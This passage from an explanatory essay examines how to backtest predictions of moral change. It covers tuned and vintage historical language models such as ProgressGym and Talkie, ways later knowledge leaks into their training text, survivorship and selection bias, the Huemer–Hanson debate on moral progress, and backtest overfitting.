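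Qiu and colleagues compared simple updating with two kinds of extrapolation. In simple updating, which amounts to the naive baseline, the AI model adopts the current century's preferences. Extrapolation codes each preference as +1 or −1 and extends the trend. One version uses a straight line. If the stand-ins preferred the second answer in the 17th century (−1) and the first in the 18th (+1), the line gives +3 for the 19th, and that preference counts three times in training. The other version fits a curve to three centuries and projects two centuries ahead.

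They ran each method with two common training techniques. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict the preferences. The table gives the better of two variants in each case.

| Method | Score with DPO | Score with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Simple updating | 31.7 | 23.3 |
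| Straight-line extrapolation | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Curved extrapolation | 30.1 | 29.5 |

With DPO, neither extrapolation beat assuming that values would stay the same. With RLHF both did, but all the RLHF scores were below the lowest DPO score. Some RLHF runs also damaged the model's ability to answer questions at all, and a round without usable answers scores zero. Extrapolation may therefore have scored better under RLHF because it did less damage, not because it predicted values better. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

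### Where later knowledge enters ProgressGym

The largest source of leakage is Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, mostly from the modern web. ProgressGym's nine centuries of text total roughly 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that. The 13th-century model was therefore trained on far more text about the abolition of slavery than about life in the 13th century.

The researchers had also run the old text through a modern model, Mistral-7B, to repair scanning errors and translate foreign languages and old forms of English into modern English. In the output, a 1491 passage about praying for the dying reads like recent prose. They instructed the model to stay faithful to the original, but translating into modern English still means choosing modern words for old moral concepts.

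Some texts have the wrong dates for a backtest. One sample record, filed under 1269, is an e-book of a medieval allegory about Saint Francis in post-medieval English, and it begins with a modern transcriber's note. When the researchers had only a range of possible years for a text, they used the midpoint, so some dates will be too early.

Next, the models learned to answer questions by training on about 3,000 modern example conversations. GPT-4 selected examples that it classified as timeless and free of values, but a modern model may fail to detect modern assumptions that it shares. The questionnaire has a similar problem. GPT-4 removed questions that required knowledge of a particular period, but one of the paper's examples is about a university student who misses a graded assignment and considers inventing a family tragedy. A 13th-century model can answer this question, but it is hard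 to tell whose values the answer reflects.

The outcome record also consists of models. A forecast for the 19th century is scored against a tuned Llama 3 rather than that century's laws or its people's documented beliefs. If Llama's present-day values remain in the model for every century, those models will be alike and predicting no change will score well. The scoring formula makes this worse, because an AI model that matched the 21st-century model at every step would get the maximum score without predicting anything.

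There are signs that this happened. When asked about God and the king, the large 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. The models for all nine centuries also had very similar values on moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but they acknowledge that the models reflect historical values only to a limited extent, and they trained a second set to improve on the first. They also caution that the texts are overwhelmingly English, that the mix of sources changes over time, and that extrapolation cannot produce a new moral concept. The last point matters for a test of moral prediction because a trend in answers about loyalty and harm would not have produced the idea of animal rights.

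### What tuning changes

Tuning quickly gives a model the style of a period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used a separate model to estimate when each continuation was written. Without tuning, GPT-4o sounded like the 21st century, even when it was shown 20 period examples and told to match them. A smaller OpenAI model tuned on about 2,000 passages wrote continuations that were almost indistinguishable from the real books by this measure.

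The researchers then ran a harder test with 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Expert readers saw the real passage beside three model-written answers and had to pick out the real one. They chose it 56% of the time and the tuned model's answer 30% of the time. If the tuned model had been fully convincing, the two figures would have been about equal.

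The experts found it hard to judge whether a single passage suited 1914. They disagreed, for example, about how ethnocentric a writer of the time should sound. A moral backtest depends on this kind of judgement, which a period style or a correct date for beriberi's causes does not settle. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliably simulating historical perspectives may require training on period text from the start. ProgressGym tuned its models on much more text than they did, so the models may have changed more deeply, but they have not been tested comparably.

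### Training only on old text

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans proposed training models only on text up to a particular date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. One purpose was backtesting. A tester could give a model with a 2019 cutoff early news of the pandemic and ask what would happen next. Evans also suggested asking a model with a 1989 cutoff to reinvent later ideas such as the web. These examples come from forecasting and science, but the same method could apply to changes in moral opinion.

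The main obstacles are data and cost. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and $200 million. Developers could expand a small collection by training a weak model on clean text from before 1900 and using it to write variations of that text, which would then help train a stronger model. Using a modern model to write the variations would be easier but could introduce later knowledge. To save money, developers could train one model on text up to 2021, then continue training two copies, one with newer text and one without.

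Several teams have since built such models, all much smaller than Evans had in mind.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

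Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, chose 1930 as the cutoff for their model's training text because American copyright had expired on works published up to then. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ended TypewriterLM's training text just before the First World War. Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, has several cutoffs, so a tester could ask the same question as of different years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

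### Checking the cutoff

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of events. If the model gives a text the probability *P*, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂ *P* / (length of the text in bytes).

Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's measured surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise near the cutoffs of several historical models, but not in a modern Llama model. These results are good evidence that the cutoffs are broadly real, though an average over thousands of events can hide a few hundred leaked documents.

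Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 individual events from 1700 to 2025. An answer counted as recall if it included correct information that was not in the question. The table gives results for versions of the models trained to answer questions and for GPT-1900, a smaller model whose training text stops in 1900.

| Model | Recall of events before the cutoff | Recall of events after the cutoff | Second figure as a share of the first |
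|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

TypewriterLM seems to leak less than Talkie, but it also recalls much less from before its cutoff, so it leaks more relative to what it recalls. The comparison is rough because it rests on only about nine leaked events for Talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and some of these may be correct by chance.

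Even a few leaks can matter if they concern events that bear on the moral change being predicted. Some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into Talkie. Someone in 1930 who knew how that war ended would have had a large advantage in predicting what people would later think of eugenics or colonial rule. In an earlier version of TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, the leak included the outcome of a moral change, since its output correctly stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation.

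### How later text and values still get in

Luo and colleagues traced the statement about the Civil Rights Act to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library record dates the journal to 1789, when the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the date filter. TypewriterLM learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 in the same way, from a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882.

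The Ranke-4B team tries to avoid such errors by dropping documents with doubtful dates. Daniel Göttlich, one of the developers, told the user vintermann on Hacker News in 2025 that if a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest. The team also checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it. Using the latest date excludes some usable text, but for a backtest this is safer than including text from after the cutoff.

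Reprints cause a different problem because they can add newer text to an old book. George Fitzhugh's *Cannibals All!*, a defence of slavery, appeared in 1857, but a 1960 edition opens with an introduction by the historian C. Vann Woodward. If a collection dates the whole volume to 1857, the model learns from the introduction how the dispute over slavery ended and how later readers judged Fitzhugh. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect anachronistic phrases, but acknowledge that it missed some documents.

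Scanned pages also have to be converted into text. Older software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output performs only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. Modern AI models read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these models sometimes insert modern facts. The team is therefore developing its own text recognition system for old documents.

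The last step, teaching a model to converse, may matter most for moral questions. Levine and colleagues began with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained Talkie to earn higher ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and afterwards used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The ratings were for following instructions, not for moral views, but Levine and colleagues say that this kind of training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". An earlier version spoke in lists after such training. Training on a modern model's ratings may also move some of Talkie's moral judgments closer to that model's.

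TypewriterLM's developers took the stricter precaution of limiting its example answers to common function words and words from a particular passage written before 1914. This rules out terms like "human rights abuses", but a modern model still helped to choose which answers were good enough to keep. Even an answer made entirely of old words can be one that few people at the time would have given. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in ways their tests do not detect, since values are harder to date than facts.

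The simplest precaution in a backtest is to use the base version of a model, from before chat training. A base model is awkward to question, but a tester can still measure the probability it assigns to a given statement.

### Which texts survive

Even a perfectly dated collection reflects later choices. Evans calls this "a shadow of the future on past data", because what people store depends on what they care about. Suppose that 10% of the pamphlets printed in 1830 argued for abolition. If libraries kept 60% of these because the cause became famous, but only 20% of the rest, the share among surviving pamphlets is

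(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%.

In a hypothetical case where abolitionism is two and a half times as common in the surviving pamphlets as in all those published, a model trained on the surviving ones would probably assign abolition a higher probability than a model trained on all of them. This would happen even if every document were genuine and correctly dated. The bias could also go the other way if authorities destroyed the writings of a movement that later won. A complete run of a newspaper largely avoids this problem, but few such collections are large enough to train a model.

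The surviving texts also represent some people much better than others. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library, with an emphasis on American publications. Enslaved people, servants and most women published little. A model trained on such text may be a reasonable guide to what educated men argued about but a poor one to what the whole population believed. If a moral change began among people who left few books, the model could miss it because of its training text rather than the forecasting method.

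A model with a 1930 cutoff doesn't necessarily reflect the views of 1930, because its training text spans many decades. Most of TypewriterLM's training text, for example, dates from the 19th century. When asked about women's work, such a model may mix the views of 1850 with those of 1910. If the mixture is more traditional than opinion was at the cutoff, a forecast starts from an inaccurate baseline.

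### Do the models speak for their period?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many questions specify a point of view. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The historian wrote that Indians had led the way, while a British colonial report of 1882 gave Macaulay the credit. A model that produces a single "view of the time" will get one of these two views wrong.

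The first of the researchers' two scoring methods compared the probability a model assigned to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigned to false or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base version did best, with a Brier score of 0.157. A modern model with the same design, trained on web text, scored 0.163. Conversational training lowered Talkie's accuracy by this method on questions of knowledge and inference from 44% to 25%.

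In the second, the models wrote their own answers, and the ranking reversed. On questions that called for a passage suited to a particular writer or character, Talkie scored 33, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 72 and GPT-6 Astra 71. Authentic answers score about 90. The modern models are far more capable and can reason about what a period writer would have said, which evidently matters more than not knowing about later events.

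The modern models tend to exaggerate how the past differs from the present, for instance by making women in 19th-century fiction too pious. A forecaster who used such a model's account of 1850 as the starting point for a moral backtest would overestimate how far opinion later moved. Talkie avoids some of this caricature but often fails to give a good answer at all. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested represents the past in a fully persuasive way.

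Weak ability also makes a failed forecast hard to interpret. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM got 28% right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and Talkie got 36%. If such a model fails to predict a moral change, the ideas of its time may have contained no sign of it, or the model may have been unable to infer the change from the signs that existed. A correct forecast would be more informative, provided the tester could rule out a leak.

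### From the model's views to later moral change

*Time Machine Experiments* is the most direct study so far of a historical model's moral views, though its subjects were people living today. It assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. They then tried to predict how the model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household.

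Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. At first, both groups thought that people had valued these things more in the past. Among those who met Talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the perceived decline disappeared. It hardly changed in the other group. The difference between the groups was 0.79 points (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15).

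This is convincing evidence that talking to such a model can change how people see the past, but it does not show that their new view is more accurate. A model that made the people of 1930 seem harsher than they were could have had the same effect.

No published study appears to have scored a historical language model on moral changes after its training cutoff. ProgressGym has the closest aim, but its models are tuned on old text rather than trained only on it, and it uses other models' answers as the outcomes. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Ranke-4B team mentions forecasting elections and reconstructing historical beliefs among its goals. Talkie's surprise test covers only later events that happened. To measure foresight, a tester would also need equally detailed descriptions of events that did not happen.

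Such a test is possible with existing models. In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and the GSS began repeating the question in 1972. A tester could give Talkie's base version two sentences, one saying that most Americans approved in 1972 and the other that most disapproved. If the total surprise is 40 bits for the first sentence and 38 for the second, the model assigns the second 2² = 4 times the probability of the first, which amounts to a 20% forecast of majority approval. A majority did approve in 1972, so the Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Because the difference in probability may come from the wording, the tester should average over many phrasings and check whether the forecast changes when the sentences say 1930 instead of 1972.

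Giving the same sentences to Talkie's modern twin would roughly show how much later knowledge helps. Levine and colleagues trained the twin with the same amount of computation, so it is a closer match than the control models available for most commercial systems. But its training text is also cleaner and covers different subjects, which also affects its forecasts. If the twin gave majority approval a 70% chance and Talkie gave it 20%, the 50-point difference could not all be attributed to leakage.

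## Choosing which moral changes count

Outcome selection means choosing which moral changes to test on while knowing how they turned out. It can inflate a method's score even if the forecaster has no later knowledge and every source is correctly dated. For example, a tester who asks Talkie about married women's jobs has thought of the topic largely because opinion on it changed.

### Counting only the winners

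Suppose 40 reform causes had organised supporters in 1850 and ten of them had won by 1950. A method that uses only texts from before 1850 predicts that 24 of the 40 will win. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented example | Won by 1950 | Had not won by 1950 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method endorsed the cause | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Method did not endorse it | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

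A study of famous reforms covers only the ten causes that won. The method endorsed nine of them, so the study reports 90% success. The full table of 40 causes also includes 30 that lost, and the method endorsed half of those. Only 37.5% of the causes it endorsed won, compared with 25% of all causes.

The method still has some value, since only one of the 16 causes it rejected won. But the 90% figure would mislead forecasters who used it. Assigning a 90% chance to each endorsed cause and 10% to every other cause gives an average Brier score of 0.33. Assigning the base rate of 25% to all 40 causes gives 0.19, which is better. Using the correct figures of 37.5% for endorsed causes and 6.25% for the rest gives 0.16.

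Let *s* be the share of winners that a method endorses, *f* the share of losers that it endorses, and *b* the base rate. Then

P(win | endorsed) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A study that covers only winning moral causes can measure the share of winning causes that a method endorses (*s*), but not the share of losing causes it endorses (*f*). If *s* is 0.9 and a quarter of all causes win (*b* = 0.25), endorsed causes win 75% of the time when *f* is 0.1, but only 25% of the time when *f* is 0.9. In the second case, endorsed causes win no more often than causes in general, so an endorsement doesn't help predict which will win. The fit between slavery and Appiah's three signs is also evidence only about *s*, because abolition was a winning cause.

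### Failed funds and fast-growing countries

Survivorship bias inflates mutual fund results in the same way, because funds tend to disappear after performing badly. Elton, Gruber and Blake measured this bias in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996) by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received.

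Estimates of survivorship bias in mutual fund returns range from zero to two percentage points a year, according to Carhart's *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (1997), which also cites estimates of 1.4 and 0.8 points from other studies. More recently, *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the asset manager Dimensional, put the bias at 0.6 points a year for the median American stock fund between 1991 and 2020. Such amounts are large for funds that compete over fractions of a point.

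Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that survivorship can also make luck look like skill. Suppose that 100 cautious funds earn nothing each year, while 100 risky funds each gain or lose 20% a year on a coin toss. If the database drops every fund that has a losing year, then after two years it contains the 100 cautious funds and about 25 risky ones that gained 20% twice. First-year returns predict second-year returns perfectly in this database, even though they have no predictive value in the full data. But one study that Carhart cites found that, in real data, dropping failed funds made past performance look less predictive than it was.

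A history that covers only the causes people still remember has similar gaps. Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851 and about a dozen states followed within a few years, but most of these laws were gone within two decades. A test of whether early victories predict lasting ones has to include these short-lived laws.

Political scientists call the problem selection on the dependent variable. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) examined the theory that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all combined fast growth with weak or controlled unions. Geddes rated labour repression on a four-point scale in these and many other developing countries and compared the ratings with growth from 1960 to 1982. Across all these countries, repression explained only 7% of the variation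 in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative.

Within East Asia alone, repression explained 56% of the variation in economic growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing fast-growing countries, even though nobody had selected them for their growth rates. A tester who draws moral causes from a reference book on human rights makes a similar choice, because such books mostly include causes that succeeded.

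Geddes does not claim to have refuted the theory, since other factors could be hiding a real effect. She also defends studies of selected cases as a good source of ideas. A close study of abolition can suggest why some causes win, but researchers have to test that explanation on other cases.

### Huemer and Hanson on moral progress

The choice of which moral changes to test would hardly matter if they had all gone the same way. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that very nearly all of them have moved towards liberalism, a broad outlook that he defines as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He finds dramatic liberal shifts on war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation, and writes that it is "difficult to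 think of any issue" on which attitudes have moved the other way.

Huemer uses this trend to argue for moral realism, the view that some things are objectively right or wrong. He thinks the trend is unlikely to be chance because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have gone on for centuries and have reached almost every society. If each reform had a separate cause, their happening together would be a large coincidence. Industrialisation might have made slavery unprofitable, but something else would have had to make torture less attractive and votes for women more popular at about the same time.

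Huemer's explanation is that people can reason about ethics, but emotion, self-interest and culture distort their conclusions. A few people in each generation recognize some of their society's errors. They tend to argue better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation starts from there. For example, John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Once people accepted his position, later reformers could extend it.

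In *Testing Moral Progress* (2015), the economist Robin Hanson asks what else should be true if humanity were learning moral facts. Moral change should be fastest when people gain the most relevant experience or do the most thinking, so the rapid change of the last two centuries would have to be explained by one or the other. People should also learn from other countries' moral views, which makes it hard to explain why countries still differ so much.

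Hanson's third implication is that opinion should not follow a steady trend. If *p*ₜ is a rational person's confidence at time *t* that slavery is wrong, and *I*ₜ is everything known by then, then

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ] = *p*ₜ.

Anyone who expects to be more confident next year already has a reason to be more confident now. Only unexpected evidence should change their mind, and it could raise or lower their confidence.

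This objection to Huemer is weak because his theory does not assume such ideal learners. People who shed their biases slowly can follow a steady trend, and Hanson acknowledges that the argument assumes rational belief. The differences between countries are a more serious problem. Hanson attributes them to wealth, arguing that richer nations hold more liberal values, that nations become more liberal as they grow richer, and that unusual jumps in wealth bring unusual jumps in values. Huemer had considered a version in which genes make people liberal in prosperous societies, and objected that evolution had no time to produce such genes. Hanson replies that wealth can change values whether or not anyone can trace the genetic mechanism.

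The post cites research on national values but gives no figures, so Hanson's verdict that the choice between wealth and moral learning as explanations "isn't even close" is too strong. In countries that become poorer for a long time, liberalisation should stall or reverse if wealth drives it, but mostly continue if moral learning does. A backtest could compare the two explanations, but only if it included countries where liberalisation had stalled.

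### Causes that won and lost again

Counterexamples are not very hard to find. Each cause in the table had committed supporters who regarded it as a moral reform.

| Cause | Greatest success | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Banning alcohol in the United States | A national ban took effect in 1920 | The country repealed it in 1933 |
| Sterilising people considered unfit | About 30 US states had such laws by the mid-1930s | Most states repealed them after the 1960s |
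| Abolishing lotteries in the United States | No state lottery was operating by 1895 | New Hampshire started one in 1964, and 45 states now have them |
| Keeping contraceptives out of the US mail | Congress banned them in 1873 | Congress lifted the ban in 1971 |
| Ending the eating of meat | English campaigners founded the Vegetarian Society in 1847 | Most people in Britain still eat meat |

Over longer periods, some of Huemer's own examples count against a steady trend. Slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe by about 1200, but from the sixteenth century Europeans built plantation economies on it. A character in Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) similarly argues that someone writing in 1750, after three centuries of European conquest, could have concluded that history tends towards colonialism and that colonialism must therefore be right. Huemer also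 mentions that people born in ancient Greece would have been more likely to accept homosexuality than many religious people today, so attitudes moved towards condemnation before they moved back.

Huemer's best answer is that his theory predicts a long-run tendency with many setbacks. He expects biases such as greed and group loyalty to lead societies astray, so the growth of plantation slavery is unsurprising. More importantly, the illiberal victories did not last. Americans gave up Prohibition and compulsory sterilisation, slavery is now illegal everywhere, and no country where women can vote seems likely to take that right away. If liberal victories generally last longer than illiberal ones, that difference needs an explanation, and listing temporary liberal defeats does not explain it.

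This is a good defence of the existence of a long-run trend, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who has to say which moral changes will last and for how long. Eugenics had the kind of supporters that Huemer's theory favours, including biologists, doctors and university presidents. A forecaster in 1925 who relied on the arguments of educated reformers would probably have expected eugenics to spread.

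The word "gratuitous" in Huemer's definition also leaves room for hindsight. The United States has restricted cocaine and opium for more than a century, although both were widely available in 1900. A supporter of these restrictions can say that the coercion is not gratuitous and therefore not illiberal. Prohibition's supporters said much the same about alcohol, which they thought enslaved drinkers. If Prohibition had lasted, historians today might count it as a victory for human dignity.

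### End dates and present-day labels

Even with a complete list of causes, a tester has to decide when to check which ones have won, because a cause such as Prohibition can win and lose again within 15 years. In the invented example, suppose that by 1925 all ten lasting winners had won, and three of the endorsed losers had won and not yet lost again. Ending the test that year would raise the success rate of endorsed causes from 37.5% to 50%.

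Geddes gives a real case from economics. Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's competing interest groups would eventually learn that nobody gained from inflation, and that it would then come under control. His data ended in 1961. Annual inflation was 84% in 1955 and 33% in 1959, but only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that anyone had learned the lesson. The policies of a conservative president better explained the two years of lower inflation.

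A tester could count a moral change only if it lasted, say, 25 years. This would exclude Prohibition but not compulsory sterilisation, since Virginia passed its law in 1924 and repealed it only in 1974. A longer minimum would exclude recent reforms that may well be permanent. Reporting results for several durations is safer than picking the one that seems right in retrospect.

People who live after a change also decide whether to call it progress, and the past can seem to approach their values even if opinion has drifted at random. Suppose a society has views on 100 issues, and chance moves each view one step up or down every decade. The expected squared distance between its values today and its values *t* decades ago is 100*t*, which falls from 2,000 two centuries ago to 1,000 one century ago and 0 today. A historian who judges by today's values will therefore see two centuries of steady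 improvement. A historian writing a hundred years later will also see steady improvement, but towards different values.

Random drift would not explain why so many countries moved in similar directions, so the similarity remains good evidence for Huemer. But countries did not move independently, a point made in Alexander's dialogue. Britain's political institutions influenced India's, for example, much as people in many countries copied the custom of wearing ties. A tester who counts each country as separate evidence for a trend will overstate the evidence.

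The tester can keep present-day judgment out of the labels by defining the liberal side with data from the as-of date. The GSS has asked respondents since the 1970s whether they consider themselves liberal or conservative. In a backtest from 1980, the liberal side of each question could be the one self-described liberals favoured in that year's survey. This rule will sometimes give odd results, but nobody can adjust it to fit what happened later.

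### The one-direction baseline

If most opinions in a test became more liberal, a forecaster can score well by always predicting liberalisation. If 16 of 20 opinions moved in the liberal direction, for example, the rule "everything liberalises" is right 80% of the time, far better than a coin flip. An 80% score from a more sophisticated method is therefore not evidence that it can predict which issues will liberalise and which won't.

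The remedy is to use the rule as a baseline. Let *y*_T be the share of people on the liberal side of a question at the as-of date, and let *γ* be the average yearly movement towards the liberal side on all questions before that date, on the logit scale. The one-direction baseline for *τ* years later is

logit(*ŷ*_{T+τ}) = logit(*y*_T) + *γτ*.

With *γ* = 0.03, support would grow from 40% to about 47% in ten years. Because *γ* is the same for every question, a method can beat this baseline only by predicting which opinions will move faster, more slowly or in the opposite direction.

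The simple baseline rule is especially relevant to moral argument theory. The theory expects liberals to adopt the advantaged opinions first, so it will often predict the same direction as the rule. Both would have predicted a rise in support for immigrants' rights when it fell, so that case doesn't show which predicts better.

Research on the expanding circle shows how a theory can predict more than the common direction. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) used texts from the 1830s to the 1990s to measure whether 84 words, such as "sister", "stranger", "dog" and "river", appeared in contexts more like those of words for concern or those of words for indifference. Over time, the words for people, animals and the environment became more strongly associated with concern.

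This overall rise is what "everything liberalises" would predict, so Leach and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. If the moral circle is expanding, concern should grow faster for strangers and animals than for family members. If a rising tide lifts all boats, concern should grow about equally for everyone. Only the first possibility requires a forecaster to know something about particular groups. The study also has a small survivorship problem, because it kept only words for concern and indifference that its models covered in every period, which excluded words that had fallen out of use.

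### What diplomats thought important

To test whether people at the time could have picked out the important cases, researchers need a record of everything those people might have picked. Diplomatic history comes unusually close to having one. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department stored between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

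The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 details, such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. They also trained a computer model on the text and other details of cables from 1973 to 1978, then tested it on cables from 1979.

| 1979 cables | Diplomats' apparent view | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables marked as important | 770 | 200 |
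| Of these, cables that historians later chose | 17 | 27 |
| Chosen cables that were missed | 151 | 141 |

About 2% of the cables that diplomats had thought important ended up in the official record, compared with 0.05% of all cables, so the diplomats did have some foresight. The model did better, with 13.5% of its picks ending up in the record. Of its 173 false alarms, 83 were near misses, on the same subjects as cables that the historians chose.

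One of the model's worst misses was a brief cable about reviewing the department's policy against hiring gay people, which received the second-lowest score of all the chosen cables. It was unclassified, had an administrative label and was the only one of its kind in the official volumes for those years. Historians now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. A tester looking for early signs of that moral change would easily pick out this cable, but almost nothing about it stood out in the 1970s.

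The study probably overstates what anyone could have foreseen. The model learned from the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, which the historians had not yet made in 1979. Risi and colleagues also used the cut-off scores that gave the best results, and two historians who knew the period assigned the weights for apparent importance. But the diplomats were deciding how to handle messages, and they might have done better if someone had asked them to predict what historians would value.

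The results also show that an easy sample can make a forecaster look more accurate than they are. When the researchers compared the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the diplomats' apparent view scored 0.86 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. When they included all the cables, the score fell to 0.05. A moral backtest that includes one forgotten cause for every famous one resembles the easier, equal-sized comparison.

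### Building a register of causes

The most thorough remedy is a register of every cause that was active at the as-of date, compiled from period sources such as newspapers, petitions and directories of societies. The tester then follows each cause to the end date, as Elton and colleagues did with the funds of 1976. Causes merge and change their names, so the register should list specific demands instead of organisations. The Chartists, a British working-class movement, made six demands in 1838. The movement had collapsed by the 1850s, but Britain eventually adopted every demand except annual parliamentary elections. It introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and votes for all men in 1918. A register that listed only the Chartists would record one failure and miss the five successes.

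The tester must also decide what counts as a cause. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that researchers often disagree about the right frame of comparison. Suppose the tester adds 40 hopeless causes to the invented example, none of which won or was endorsed by the method. The success rate of endorsed causes stays at 37.5%, but the base rate falls from 25% to 12.5%. The method now seems better because its endorsed causes succeed at three times the base rate instead of one and a half times. The tester could limit this padding by setting a minimum size, such as 1,000 signatures on a petition, before looking at any outcomes.

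Even a complete register can omit causes that ended before the as-of date. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, warn that data sets covering every country can still mislead if the factor under study affected which countries survived. The same can happen with moral causes. Suppose a cause lasted until 1850 only if it had either strong arguments or rich supporters. Every surviving cause with weak arguments would then have rich supporters. If money helps causes win, strong arguments will look less useful than they are. Starting the register earlier reduces this problem, but earlier records are poorer.

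If compiling a full register takes too much work, the tester can study all the known winners and a random sample of failed causes as controls. In the invented example, ten winners and ten of the 30 losers would give about nine endorsed winners and five endorsed losers, for an apparent success rate of 64%. Each sampled loser represents three in the register, so the tester has to count it three times, which gives the correct rate of 9 / (9 + 15), or 37.5%. To make this correction, the tester needs at least a rough count of all the failed causes.

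For recent decades, a long-running survey can serve as a ready-made register. The tester can use every moral question in the survey at the as-of date, rather than choosing some, as Ghenis did with 16 from the GSS, but some questions will have no later results. Suppose the survey had 100 moral questions, 60 of them have later results, and a method predicted the right direction for 42 of those 60. Its success rate is 70% on the 60 questions, but on all 100 it could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on how opinion moved on the other 40.

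## Trying many methods on few historical cases

A tester who runs many methods and reports the best can get a misleading score, even with a complete register of causes, correctly dated sources and a forecaster without later knowledge. The tester uses the known outcomes to choose the method, although no outcome leaks into any single forecast. Finance researchers call this backtest overfitting.

Suppose a method predicts whether support for each of ten moral opinions will rise or fall, and does so by flipping a coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 56 have at least eight right, so the method has a 5.5% chance of scoring eight or more. If a tester tries 20 such methods, all independent, the chance that at least one scores eight or more is

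1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 68%.

The winning method would get five out of ten new opinions right on average, but readers who don't see the other methods will think it is 80% accurate.

If readers know about all 20 tries, they can require a stronger result from each one. To keep the overall chance of a false success at 5%, they should count a try as a success only if coin flips would do as well no more than 0.26% of the time. Coin flips get at least nine out of ten right 1.1% of the time, so only a perfect score passes. With 53 tries, even a perfect score would not be enough.

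### What counts as a try

A run counts as a try if its result could have changed what the tester reported. A tester with three prompts, four language models, two ways of coding the outcomes, three as-of dates and the choice of keeping or dropping one awkward variable has 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 possible tests. If the tester stops after the twelfth because its result looks good, but would have continued if it had looked bad, that is 12 tries. Rerunning the same prompt and keeping the better answer also counts.

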